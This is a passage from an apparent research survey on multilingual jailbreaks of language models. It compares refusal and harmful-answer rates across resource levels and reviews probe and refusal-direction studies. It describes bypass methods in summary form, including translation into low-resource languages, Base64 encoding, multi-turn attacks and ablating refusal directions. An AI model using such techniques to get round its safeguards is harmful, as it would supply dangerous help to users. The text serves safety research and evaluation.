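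These rankings compare jailbreak methods, but their likely cause matters for languages too. Souly and colleagues found that the methods that best overcame refusals also tended to make models less capable. To separate the two effects, they tried 37 methods on Dolphin, a model whose makers had removed its safety training, so any change in its scores had to come from a change in its ability. They then applied the same methods to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. Its accuracy was normally 75%, but Bowen and colleagues report that every version of the Base64 encoding they tried brought it below 15%.

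Bowen and colleagues cite translation, like Base64, as an example of an "empty" jailbreak. That label seems fair for their Scots Gaelic answer but too broad for translation in general. GPT-4o could barely answer exam questions in Base64, but it did nearly as well on OpenAI's science questions in Swahili as in English. Translation into a language the model handles well reduces its ability only slightly, so whether the attack is empty depends on the language and the model.

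### Graded scores in ten languages

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* is mainly about deleting the parts of a model that produce harmful text, but it also gives StrongREJECT scores for three unmodified models. The researchers used Google Translate to translate requests about malware, physical harm, privacy violations, hate speech and adult content. The scores below are for these translations with no other jailbreak. English is separate from the other high-resource languages, and each group has three languages.

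| Model | English | High-resource | Mid-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.026 | 0.062 | 0.105 | 0.107 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.088 | 0.050 | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.095 | 0.052 | 0.056 | 0.081 |

Llama's score quadruples from English to the mid-resource languages and then levels off. The difference of 0.002 between the mid-resource and low-resource groups is much smaller than the variation of about 0.015 between repeated runs. The two Qwen models' scores are highest in English, fall in the other high-resource languages and rise again in the low-resource ones. None of the three models has a clear peak in the mid-resource group, although Llama's highest score for a single language is in Korean (0.153).

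The gaps between language groups are also smaller in the graded scores than in Atil and colleagues' counts of unsafe answers. On plain requests, they found that Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers about four and a half times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, and Qwen2.5 14B more than seven times as often. The graded scores differ by factors of about 1.7 and 1.5. This could be partly because Atil and colleagues left out invalid answers, while answers with nothing useful in them lower a graded average. But the two studies also used different requests and somewhat different languages, so the measure may not explain the whole difference.

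Within the low-resource group, both Qwen models score lowest in Bengali (about 0.03) and highest in Swahili, where the larger model reaches 0.131. For the smaller model, Javanese ties with Swahili. ChatGPT had the opposite pattern in 2023. If the scoring program reads Bengali less well than Swahili, that could explain some of the difference.

An average graded score also doesn't show how the harm is distributed across answers. A score of 0.1 could mean that the model answered a tenth of the requests perfectly and refused the rest, or that it gave nearly useless answers to all of them. The first model is more dangerous. The same researchers give the example of requests encoded in Base64, on which Qwen2.5 14B averaged 0.139. Only 21% of its answers scored above 0.3, but those answers accounted for most of the average.

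A score near zero could come from consistent refusals or from consistent nonsense. The nonsense may become usable if the next model writes the language better, so researchers need to publish the refusal rate with the graded score to show which one occurred.

Scoring the qualities of a useful answer separately can reveal differences that are lost in a single score. *Speak Easy* (Chan, Ri and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o's answers tended to be less actionable in lower-resource languages and were most actionable in English. However, their informativeness was fairly even across languages and highest in Ukrainian and Turkish.

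### Whether the answer is right

An answer can be specific and convincing but wrong. Somebody following false instructions might fail or get hurt, and few researchers have the expertise to check instructions for making a weapon. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse multiple-choice biology questions and maths problems, used jailbreaks to get answers anyway, and measured how much each jailbreak reduced accuracy.

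The researchers induced the refusals in three ways. They told some models in the system prompt not to answer questions on the subject, and trained others on examples of refusals. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded ordinary maths problems to mention crimes or weapons, which triggered the model's own safety training. To check that the rewording hadn't made the problems harder, they also wrote versions about harmless things such as unicorns and potions, and kept only the problems Claude could solve in that form.

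They called the loss of accuracy the *jailbreak tax*:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy.

The original accuracy is the model's accuracy before anyone made it refuse the subject. The accuracy after the jailbreak counts only the questions the model didn't refuse. If the original model is right on 80% of the questions and a jailbroken version is right on 60% of those it doesn't refuse, the tax is (80 − 60) / 80, or 25%.

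The loss of accuracy varied widely between jailbreaks. One method, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, reduced a model's accuracy in maths by up to 92%. Retraining a model to answer again reduced accuracy little or not at all, so the model still had the ability and the other attacks must have interfered with it. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often a jailbreak overcame refusals and how much it reduced accuracy. Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks that overcame refusals more often tended to reduce accuracy more. The findings differ perhaps because Nikolić and colleagues compared only eight kinds of attack.

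One of the eight attacks was translation into Chinese, Serbian and Swahili, which Nikolić and colleagues chose to represent high-, medium- and low-resource languages. On the hardest of five levels of competition maths, translation reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by more than 40% in relative terms. The model originally solved 44.5% of these problems, so after translation it solved less than about 27% of those it answered. The 40% figure is for the translation attack as a whole, so it doesn't show whether accuracy fell more in Swahili than in Serbian or Chinese.

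OpenAI's science questions from the previous section give a rough idea of how the loss of accuracy differs between languages. Models answer these questions without a jailbreak, but the same formula measures how much accuracy drops from English to another language.

| Model | Swahili (%) | Hausa (%) | Yoruba (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 68 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 20 | 31 |

GPT-4's losses in Hausa and Yoruba are close to the 72% it would have lost by guessing. GPT-4o's losses in the same two languages are much smaller, which suggests that answers in Yoruba can go from nearly worthless to fairly reliable between one model and its successor.

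"Jailbreak tax" is a slightly odd name when the jailbreak is translation. Nikolić and colleagues compare the model's accuracy under the translated attack with its original accuracy in English, so the tax includes any ordinary weakness at maths in Swahili, which would be there without a jailbreak. That is the right comparison for an attacker, who has to accept this weakness to use Swahili. The tax can also be used to estimate the competence curve, C, in the crossover formula, since a tax of 40% in a language means that the model is 60% as accurate there as in English.

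The method also avoids the formula's assumption that competence and refusal are independent. Nikolić and colleagues measure accuracy only on the questions a model didn't refuse, so multiplying that accuracy by the share of questions not refused gives the exact share of all questions answered correctly.

The maths test can't show how refusals vary by language in a model with ordinary safety training, because a model newly trained to refuse maths may not follow the same pattern in Serbian or Swahili. One mistake also usually ruins a maths answer, and may ruin a chemical procedure, but a threatening letter can contain several mistakes and still frighten the recipient. The loss of accuracy in maths is therefore likely to overstate the loss of usefulness for some kinds of harmful answer.

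### Usable to a speaker or to somebody who translates

An answer in Hausa that is useful to a Hausa speaker may be useless to an attacker who has to translate it, and the reverse is also possible. Most of the studies above evaluate an English back-translation. This is a reasonable test of usability for an English-speaking attacker, who would read something close to it, but a poorer test for someone who speaks the language and reads the original.

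The difference between an answer and its back-translation matters most when the text itself does the harm. Suppose somebody wants to spread a false news story among Hausa speakers. If the model's Hausa is clumsy, readers may not believe the story, but a translation program may turn it into smooth English that a judge model rates as convincing. Back-translation then overstates the harm. For instructions, back-translation could understate the harm, because a speaker may be able to follow broken sentences as long as the important words are right, while the program may mistranslate those words. An attacker who doesn't know the language has no easy way to notice the mistranslation.

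Attackers and ordinary speakers also differ in how many times they are likely to ask. Suppose a model's irrelevant answers are random but it consistently refuses the same requests. An attacker can discard each irrelevant answer and ask again until the model either refuses or complies. The harmful rate in *The Language Barrier*, which leaves out irrelevant answers, then predicts how often the attacker will succeed. For Llama 2's chat version, that is 57% in the low-resource languages and 36% in the high-resource ones. For someone who asks only once, the rates that include irrelevant answers apply, and the order reverses, with 21% in the low-resource languages and 32% in the high-resource ones.

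If the model misunderstands a request every time, asking again doesn't help, and the attacker's chances are closer to those of somebody who asks once. Real models probably misunderstand some requests every time and others only sometimes. As long as refusals are consistent, the harmful rate is therefore an upper estimate of what an attacker can get by repeating requests that the model tends to misread. If refusals vary too, repeating a request can also get past them, and the rate may be too low.

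How much an answer helps also depends on what else the person can read. Souly and colleagues chose requests that someone with internet access could answer well in less than an hour, so an attacker who reads English may gain little from even a perfect answer. A person who reads only Igala would find far less on the web, so a mediocre answer in Igala could tell them more that is new than a much better answer would tell the English reader. StrongREJECT would still score the English answer higher, because it grades only the answer.

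## Whether answers in the least-represented languages are unusable

Usable harmful answers can peak in mid-resource languages only if they become less common in the languages with the least training text. GPT-4's results in Hmong and Guarani and GPT-3.5's in Sinhala are consistent with such a drop, but both models are old, and bad translations may have lowered the Sinhala scores. If a drop comes from garbled requests rather than the model's own limits, we can infer little from it about how the model would answer someone who writes the language well.

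### What small models write in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, native speakers read the answers that four open models gave to harmful requests in four African languages. The models were Mistral, Llama, Qwen2.5 and AfriqueQwen (a Qwen model adapted for African languages), all with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers translated English requests with Google Translate, had native speakers correct them, and then wrote a second version of each request with local wording and references. Garbled requests are therefore unlikely to explain the models' failures.

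The models generally wrote coherent answers in English and much worse ones in the other languages. AfriqueQwen did worst in Twi, a language of Ghana, where it repeated itself, copied the request and inserted unrequested Bible verses. Qwen2.5 switched from Twi to French, Wolof or Yoruba, and from Amharic to Chinese and Japanese. Mistral and Llama also repeated themselves and often gave answers that had little to do with the question. All four models did poorly in Amharic, partly because they split its words into many small fragments, and some of their output was corrupted characters.

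Refusals don't seem to explain the shortage of usable answers. The researchers calculated that the models had, on average, about a 1% chance of replying with one of a list of standard refusals. Real refusal rates were probably higher, because the list would miss refusals in unusual words or in the wrong language. Still, the results resemble the bottom of the crossover.

Even a small model's answers in a low-resource language are not always nonsense. In one published example, Mistral complied with a harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili. The native speakers considered its understanding of Swahili weak overall, so this answer may be unusual, and the paper doesn't report how often this happened. A coherent answer can also be incorrect, as the jailbreak tax showed.

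In several cases, the models followed the plain translations more reliably than the localised versions. If that holds generally, an ordinary speaker who writes idiomatically could get fewer usable answers from a small model than an attacker who uses a good literal translation.

### When the translation is the problem

Many studies send machine translations to the model without correcting them. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* gives some idea of how much this matters. The researchers took 55 English conversations in which people had got a model to produce harmful content over several messages. They translated the messages with Google Translate and sent them in a fixed order to seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. In a second test, native speakers corrected the opening message and then wrote the later messages themselves in response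 to the model's replies. The table shows the average percentage of conversations that produced harmful content.

| Language | Share of Common Crawl | Fixed messages (%) | Native speakers (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.9% | 72.7 | 88.1 | +15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 0.0095% | 69.4 | 89.4 | +20.0 |
| Swahili | 0.0095% | 62.3 | 63.3 | +1.0 |
| isiZulu | 0.0011% | 49.1 | 61.7 | +12.7 |
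| isiXhosa | 0.0007% | 45.7 | 58.0 | +12.3 |

When the messages are fixed, the rate of harmful answers is lowest in the two languages with the least text, where the models also gave more irrelevant or nonsensical replies. This supports the claim that the rate drops in the least-represented languages, but it doesn't show a peak in mid-resource ones, because the rate is highest in English. The original conversations had all succeeded in English, so they were probably good at getting past refusals, and the results then depended more on how well the model could follow them.

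Single translated requests did not show the same fall. The highest rate was DeepSeek's 17.4% in isiZulu, compared with 13.0% in Swahili. That difference is about two requests, so it doesn't show a rise either.

The rates in isiZulu and isiXhosa each rose by more than 12 points when native speakers took over, which the researchers attribute to poor translation having kept them low. But the English rate rose by 15 points with no translation to correct, and the gap between English and isiXhosa widened slightly, from 27 points to 30. At least some of the increase probably came from people adapting their messages to the model's replies.

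The fixed-message averages appear to cover all seven models, while the native speakers tested only three and left out Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant. Excluding it from the fixed-message average would raise the English rate by about three points. Individual speakers' success rates in isiZulu ranged from 29% to 79%, so results depended heavily on the speaker. The Swahili result comes from one person, who had ten conversations with each of the three models.

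The paper also reports correlations of up to 0.92 between translation quality and harmful answers, presumably calculated from averages for a handful of languages. The languages with the worst translations also have the least training text, so the model's weakness in those languages could produce the same correlation as poor translation.

A cleaner test keeps the messages the same and changes only the translation. Deng and colleagues did this in 2023 and found that machine translation did not reduce harm, though most of the languages had more text than isiZulu.

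*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* took another approach and discarded the bad translations. Language models translated 296 harmful requests into six languages. A judge model rated 97% of the Haitian Creole translations as preserving both the meaning and the harmful intent, but only 74% of the Igbo ones, so garbled requests are a problem. But removing them made little difference. Among the four small models, the rate of harmful answers was 12.8 percentage points lower in Igbo than in English with all the requests, and 10.5 points lower with the 202 that three judge models had accepted. In Swahili, the difference was 9.1 points in both cases.

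The small models also struggled to understand good translations. They could state the aim of only 10% of all Igbo requests and 14% of those whose translations passed the strictest checks. Most of their drop in harm therefore seems to come from their own limits rather than from poor translation, although no native speakers checked the translations.

Native speakers avoid the mistakes that translation programs make. To the extent that garbled requests cause the fall in usable answers, tests with machine translation underestimate how much harmful help native speakers can get. An attacker who relies on translation could also get more from the same model once translation programs improve.

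### When the model answers in English

A model that writes poor Igbo can still help an attacker if it answers in English. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* paired each harmful request with the address of a web page that directly supported the harmful aim. The model could open the page before answering but did not have to. In the main test, the page was in English regardless of the language of the request.

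When the small models opened the page, they responded in English to 69% of the Swahili requests and up to 73% of the Igbo ones. The Igbo figure is an upper limit because the language detector wasn't built to recognise Igbo and may have labelled some of it as English. Two larger open models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, responded in English much less often, to 30% of the Swahili requests and up to 18% of the Igbo ones. For four closed models, the figures were 17% and up to 27%.

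When a model answers an Igbo prompt in English, an English-speaking attacker doesn't have to translate the answer, but it doesn't help someone who reads only Igbo. For the English-speaking attacker, the model's ability to read Igbo matters much more than its ability to write it. Reading a language probably takes less training data than writing it well. If so, English-speaking attackers could still get usable answers to prompts in languages the model writes badly, and usable harm from these attackers would start to fall only in languages with even less text.

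The page also helped the models answer. The small models could rarely state what an Igbo request was asking for, yet about half of their answers to those requests were harmful once they had opened the page. They may have been summarising or copying what they read. These results are therefore more informative about models with web access than about what a small model can write unaided.

The researchers isolated the effect of the answer's language by keeping the request in English, translating the page, and telling the model to answer either in English or in the page's language. Requiring answers in Igbo or Swahili reduced the small models' rate of harmful answers from 79% to 65%. The crossover predicts such a fall, but this one came mainly from Qwen2.5 3B, one of the two smallest models, and the rate barely changed without it. The larger open models and the closed ones showed no clear change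 in Igbo and Swahili overall, while requiring Chinese or Hindi raised their rates by about 12 points. Poor writing therefore clearly limited harm in only one very small model.

A more direct experiment would improve a model's command of a language and then measure how harmful its answers were. *Tongue-Tied* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) comes closest. It reported that some ways of teaching a model a new language made its harmful answers more coherent. However, the gain in quality was statistically clear only for requests in English, so it is weak evidence about competence in the new language.

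### Failures in small models, fewer refusals in larger ones

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* also separates refusals from failed answers, which were vague, incoherent or based on a misunderstanding. The table shows the average percentages after the models opened the page. The remaining responses fall into a small borderline category. "Lower-resource" means Swahili, Haitian Creole, Lao and Igbo.

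| Models | Requests in | Harmful (%) | Refused (%) | Failed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open (3–14 billion parameters) | English | 64.3 | 25.7 | 8.2 |
| Small open | lower-resource | 52.7 | 24.1 | 22.0 |
| Larger open (27–31 billion) | English | 56.0 | 32.4 | 5.0 |
| Larger open | lower-resource | 62.8 | 24.6 | 9.5 |
| Closed | English | 46.5 | 47.9 | 3.2 |
| Closed | lower-resource | 60.7 | 32.4 | 5.1 |

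Only the small models gave harmful answers less often in the lower-resource languages. They refused about as often as in English but failed nearly three times as often, so they were less harmful in these languages because they were less capable. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception among the small models and gave harmful answers more often in Swahili (74%) and Igbo (71%) than in English (63%).

In the closed models, refusals fell by about 15 points and failures rose by only two. These models could state the aim of 74% to 95% of requests in the lower-resource languages, far more than the small models could. The refusal and failure figures are estimates from a judge model's labels, which nobody checked by hand, but the contrast between the small and closed models is large.

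The models also opened the page more often in these languages, though the table doesn't show this. The closed models opened it for 39% of harmful requests in English and 73% in Igbo. For harmless requests, they opened it about 95% of the time in both languages, so the difference appeared only for harmful requests.

The next table therefore gives the percentage of requests for which the model opened the page and then answered harmfully, excluding answers that the researchers couldn't score. The languages are ordered by how much text they have in mC4, a multilingual collection of web text, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

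| Language | Tokens in mC4 (billions) | Small open (%) | Larger open (%) | Closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,733 | 32.3 | 18.8 | 17.7 |
| Chinese | 39 | 32.4 | 30.2 | 30.1 |
| Hindi | 24 | 40.1 | 22.6 | 28.2 |
| Swahili | 1.0 | 45.8 | 25.3 | 36.6 |
| Haitian Creole | 0.2 | 50.5 | 22.7 | 36.0 |
| Lao | 0.1 | 45.4 | 26.7 | 42.7 |
| Igbo | 0.09 | 46.7 | 23.5 | 55.3 |

In the closed models, harm rises almost steadily as text gets scarcer and is highest in Igbo, the language with the least text. This fits the first view and goes against a fall in harm at the bottom of the range. The small models' rates are also higher in all four lower-resource languages than in English, because they opened the page much more often. But when the researchers compared the same requests across languages, the small models' increases in Igbo and Lao could have been due to chance. The larger open models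 have their highest rate in Chinese and show no clear trend across the languages with less text.

When Gemma 4 31B, one of the larger open models, answered without opening the page, 24.5% of its Igbo replies were harmful, compared with 2.6% in English and less than 8% in each of the other languages.

Some of the answers counted as harmful may not have been usable. The judge model, GPT-4o, counted an answer as harmful if it scored at least 3 out of 5, and an answer could score 3 by giving related content without any precautions. More than a quarter of the requests were for copyrighted text. No native speakers checked the labels in Igbo or the other lower-resource languages, and a second judge model labeled fewer answers as harmful.

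The researchers had GPT-4o judge 163 answers to Igbo requests twice, once as written and once in English translation. It labelled 47% of the originals harmful and 57% of the translations. GPT-4o may have missed harmful content in the Igbo, or the translation program may have made muddled answers more coherent.

Usable harm from the closed models could still decline in languages with less text than Igbo. In the logistic version of the crossover, usable harm peaks where incompetent answers are as common as refusals. The closed models misunderstood about 26% of the Igbo requests and, by a rough estimate, refused well over a third, if leaving the page closed counts as a refusal. If misunderstanding is a fair measure of incompetence, refusals were still more common than incompetent answers in Igbo, and the peak should be in languages with even less text. The researchers tested none of those languages.

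## Why a model can recognise a harmful request and still answer it

A model may answer a harmful request because its internal processing doesn't mark the request as harmful, or marks it too weakly to trigger a refusal. The crossover predicts a mark that is too weak in languages with a moderate amount of training text, and almost no mark in those with the least. Refusal rates don't distinguish these failures, so several teams have looked for signs of recognition in the numbers a model computes as it reads a request.

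### Harmfulness and refusal directions

A language model splits text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, which researchers call *activations*. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per token, so one can treat each list as a point in a space with 3,584 dimensions. If harmful requests tend to land in one part of that space and harmless ones in another, the line between the two averages gives a direction:

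direction = average activations for harmful requests − average activations for harmless requests.

Researchers can score a new request by measuring how far its activations lie along this direction. A higher score means the request more closely resembles the harmful ones. They can also remove the part of the activations that lies along the direction, or add more of it, while the model is running. If the model stops refusing when they remove it, the direction plays some causal part in refusal.

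A *harmfulness direction* separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and a *refusal direction* is one whose strength decides whether the model refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that the two differ in three small open models working in English. They read the activations at the last word of the user's request and at the end of the fixed formatting that follows it, just before the model starts its answer. At the last word, the activations for harmful requests that the model went on to answer resembled those for other harmful requests, but by the end of the formatting they resembled those for harmless requests that the model answered.

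To test whether the harmfulness and refusal directions have different functions, Zhao and colleagues gave the models harmless requests, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and asked whether the requests could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from no to yes. Strengthening the refusal direction makes a model refuse ordinary requests, but here the answer was still no. They also found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal and leave the harmfulness signal largely intact. So, at least in English, a model can recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it.

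### How researchers score recognition

A *linear probe* is a classifier that multiplies each of a request's activations by a weight and adds the results to get one score. Researchers usually report its *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score in a language drops by the same amount, the AUC stays the same, but a model that refuses only above a fixed threshold will refuse less. To see how large the effect can be, suppose that a model refuses any request with a score above 2, and that the scores of harmful and harmless requests each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Then

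AUC = Φ(gap between the two averages / √2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The next table applies this to English and two invented languages. The last column shows what happens if the threshold moves to halfway between that language's two averages.

| Language | Average score: harmful / harmless | AUC | Harmful requests refused, threshold of 2 | Refused with own threshold: harmful / harmless |
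|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4 / 0 | 1.00 | 98% | 98% / 2% |
| Language A | 1.5 / −1 | 0.96 | 31% | 89% / 11% |
| Language B | −0.7 / −1 | 0.58 | under 1% | 56% / 44% |

The model answers most harmful requests in both A and B. A lower threshold fixes most of the problem in A, but no threshold helps much in B, because harmful and harmless requests get nearly the same scores there. The crossover predicts that languages in the middle of the range will resemble A and those at the bottom will resemble B.

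### One refusal direction for many languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether each language has its own refusal mechanism. If so, a model might fail to refuse in Yoruba simply because safety training never built one there. They used PolyRefuse, a set of harmful and harmless English requests that they translated into 13 other languages with Google Translate. Removing a refusal direction calculated from the English requests made the models answer many more harmful requests in every language. Removing directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai requests also worked, raising the share of harmful requests answered to around 90% or more in the languages where the models normally refused.

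The models behaved differently in Yoruba, the only low-resource language in the set, than in the other languages. The next table shows how often three models answered harmful requests before any intervention, along with each language's silhouette score. The score measures how cleanly the harmful and harmless requests form separate clusters, with a maximum of 1.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B: answered (%) / silhouette | Qwen2.5 7B: answered (%) / silhouette | Gemma 2 9B: answered (%) / silhouette |
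|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 / 0.50 | 9.6 / 0.39 | 0.4 / 0.31 |
| German | 3.5 / 0.22 | 13.5 / 0.24 | 1.4 / 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9 / 0.23 | 14.9 / 0.20 | 3.1 / 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0 / 0.24 | 21.0 / 0.21 | 4.5 / 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 / 0.32 | 74.0 / 0.29 | 56.6 / 0.23 |

Wang and colleagues concluded that the models share a refusal direction across languages but often fail to separate harmful from harmless requests outside English, which leaves the refusal signal too weak. The silhouette scores only partly support this. Gemma separates the requests worst in Yoruba, which fits the explanation, but Llama and Qwen separate them better in Yoruba than in German, even though they refuse far more in German. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful requests in Yoruba form a compact cluster, which can raise the score even when separation is poor. If so, the scores are weak evidence for or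 against their explanation.

Adding the English refusal direction made Gemma refuse almost everything in most languages. It also worked in Yoruba, though less reliably. Adding it there cut the share of harmful requests Gemma answered from 58% to 28%, and removing it raised the share from 57% to 87%. Wang and colleagues therefore seem to overstate the case when they argue that one can hardly switch refusal on or off in a language that safety training never reached.

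The pattern is not limited to Yoruba. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on one larger model, Qwen2.5 14B. Qwen answered 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 62% in Yoruba, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction reduced the rate to 1% in Belarusian, 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. So Qwen could refuse in Bashkir and Tajik, but seldom did without the added direction.

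Directions calculated from Bashkir or Tajik requests were much less useful. Removing the Bashkir direction had almost no effect on refusals in English. This could be because Qwen refused so few Bashkir requests that the difference between harmful and harmless ones contained hardly any refusal signal. Ivanova also found that the Bashkir signal best matched the English one in layers after the one she measured, so a direction from another layer might have worked better. She checked the machine translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi rather than of the three languages themselves, and was least confident about Bashkir.

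### Recognition without refusal in low-resource languages

Aziz and colleagues tested directly whether models detect harmful requests in the languages where they fail to refuse them. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages. On average, the three models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in mid-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones, but the rates differed widely between models.

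| Model | High-resource (%) | Mid-resource (%) | Low-resource (%) | Harmless requests refused, low-resource (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 | 5.9 |

They then calculated a single harmfulness direction from all ten high-resource languages. In those languages, removing it from a middle layer nearly eliminated Qwen's refusals and cut the other two models' refusals to below 15%, so the direction was closely connected to refusal. When they used the same direction to score requests in the remaining languages, most AUCs were above 0.85, and the lowest were still far above chance. Some of the high AUCs came from languages in which the models refused few harmful requests.

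Low-resource languages therefore looked like language A. Their harmful requests still scored higher than their harmless ones, but lower than harmful requests in high-resource languages. Adding the direction restored many refusals, and languages with less data needed more of it.

This suggested the repair mentioned earlier, which needs only 64 examples per language. Aziz and colleagues trained a classifier on activations from the high-resource languages and used the examples to reset its threshold for each low-resource language. When the classifier labelled a request harmful, they added the harmfulness direction, and otherwise they removed it. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from about 10% to 12.7%. Without the examples in the target language, the repair still helped Qwen and Gemma but made Llama worse at refusing harmful requests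 while answering harmless ones.

The repair also raised refusal rates on requests that native speakers had written or edited in five varieties of Indonesian and related languages, so the result doesn't depend on machine-translated requests. The rates rose from 6% to 68% in Qwen, 15% to 89% in Gemma and 16% to 60% in Llama.

The requests that the models still answered show the limits of a new threshold. In Gemma, the classifier had wrongly labelled 94% of these requests harmless. In Qwen, it had correctly labelled 68% of them harmful, but Qwen answered them even after the direction was strengthened. In Amharic, the extreme case, the classifier caught 84% of the harmful requests, but Qwen still answered most of those. Raising the score often didn't make Qwen refuse in Amharic, so a low score is only part of its problem there.

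Some refusals may also have little to do with whether the request is harmful. Before the repair, Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 39.8% of harmless ones. Measured refusal rates in Yoruba also depend on the judge model. On what appears to be the same test set, Aziz and colleagues' judge classified 67% of Gemma's responses to harmful requests as refusals, while Wang and colleagues' figures imply a refusal rate of 43%.

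### The break between Minionese's second and third groups

Ifebi and colleagues designed their benchmark, Minionese, to make recognition harder to fake. They paired each of 385 harmful requests with a harmless one of similar length and structure, for instance by replacing a call for violence with a call for peace. Google Translate then put both versions into 17 other languages. The 18 languages form four groups:

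- English, Spanish, Chinese, German and French
- Arabic, Russian, Korean and Japanese
- Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili
- Yoruba, Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Guarani and Javanese.

Under plain translation, the share of harmful requests that Llama 3.1 8B didn't refuse rose from about 8% in the first group to over 70% in the last two. Ifebi and colleagues describe a sharp break between the second and third groups, where their reported refusal figure falls from 75% to 31% in both Llama and Aya Expanse 8B, and from 88% to 50% in Qwen2.5 7B.

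Those percentages seem to be shares of the 16 combinations of four languages and the benchmark's four kinds of altered prompt, not shares of requests, because each matches a whole number of sixteenths (31% is 5 out of 16 and 88% is 14 out of 16). The break therefore probably describes all four kinds of prompt together. Plain translation has at least one clear exception, since Llama failed to refuse only 15% of the plainly translated requests in Hindi, which is in the third group. The evidence for an S-shaped refusal curve is weaker than the reported break suggests.

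The probe results fit the crossover better. Ifebi and colleagues trained a separate probe for each language and layer. In the first three groups, AUC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onwards. In Yoruba and Zulu, it fell close to chance in the late layers of all three models. So the models still distinguished harmful from harmless requests in the third group, where they often failed to refuse, but that distinction faded in some of the lowest-resource languages.

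In Swahili, a model can encode whether a request is harmful without using that information to refuse. A probe trained on Swahili requests could separate harmful ones from harmless ones, but both kinds were almost equally far along the direction most closely connected to refusal. Qwen failed to refuse 96% of harmful requests in Swahili and 75% in Yoruba, so its failure rate seems to fall at the bottom of the resource range. Aya failed to refuse 95% in Swahili, compared with an average of about 35% in the fourth group. Llama showed no such fall and refused none of the harmful requests in Yoruba.

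Aziz and colleagues found the same rankings with a different judge, which makes the rankings more credible. Qwen refused harmful requests about twice as often in Yoruba as in Swahili, while Llama refused them about half as often in Yoruba as in Swahili. But Qwen's extra refusals are poor evidence that it recognised harm better in Yoruba, because it refused harmless Yoruba requests nearly as often as harmful ones.

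These rates also don't measure usable harm. Ifebi and colleagues discarded incoherent answers, then counted any remaining answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. Almost every answer passed their coherence filter, which checked whether it was in the expected language or English, had valid characters and was at least 20 characters long. The filter didn't check whether the answer made sense or addressed the request, so a fluent paragraph on the wrong subject would pass.

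The difference could be large. In Anyanwu and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 8B also refused no Yoruba requests, but only 11% of its answers were harmful. *AfriGuard* (2026), which rates the safety and linguistic quality of answers separately, likewise found many more answers that were both unsafe and badly written in African languages than in English.

### Harmless requests that sound harmful

The harmless requests in PolyRefuse come from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and most look nothing like requests for help with a crime. A probe could separate them from the harmful requests by subject, vocabulary or even length. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) argue that this is why models still seem to recognise harmful requests so well after translation.

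They trained probes on English requests and tested them in nine other languages. In the easy test, the harmless requests came from Alpaca. In the hard test, all the requests came from XSTest, which contains harmless requests that sound dangerous and harmful ones with similar wording. The table shows the AUCs for some of the languages and the group Balani and Panda put each one in.

| Language | Group | Easy test, Qwen2.5 7B | Hard test, Qwen2.5 7B | Hard test, Aya Expanse 8B |
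|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| French | high | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mandarin | high | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Vietnamese | mid | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Arabic | mid | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Hindi | mid | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Telugu | low | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Swahili | low | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Amharic | low | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

In Qwen, the average drop from the easy test to the hard one was 0.017 for high-resource languages, 0.042 for mid-resource and 0.276 for low-resource. In Amharic, the probe did little better than guessing. Balani and Panda conclude that recognition itself weakens in low-resource languages, and that resetting a threshold can improve refusals even when the signal behind them is poor.

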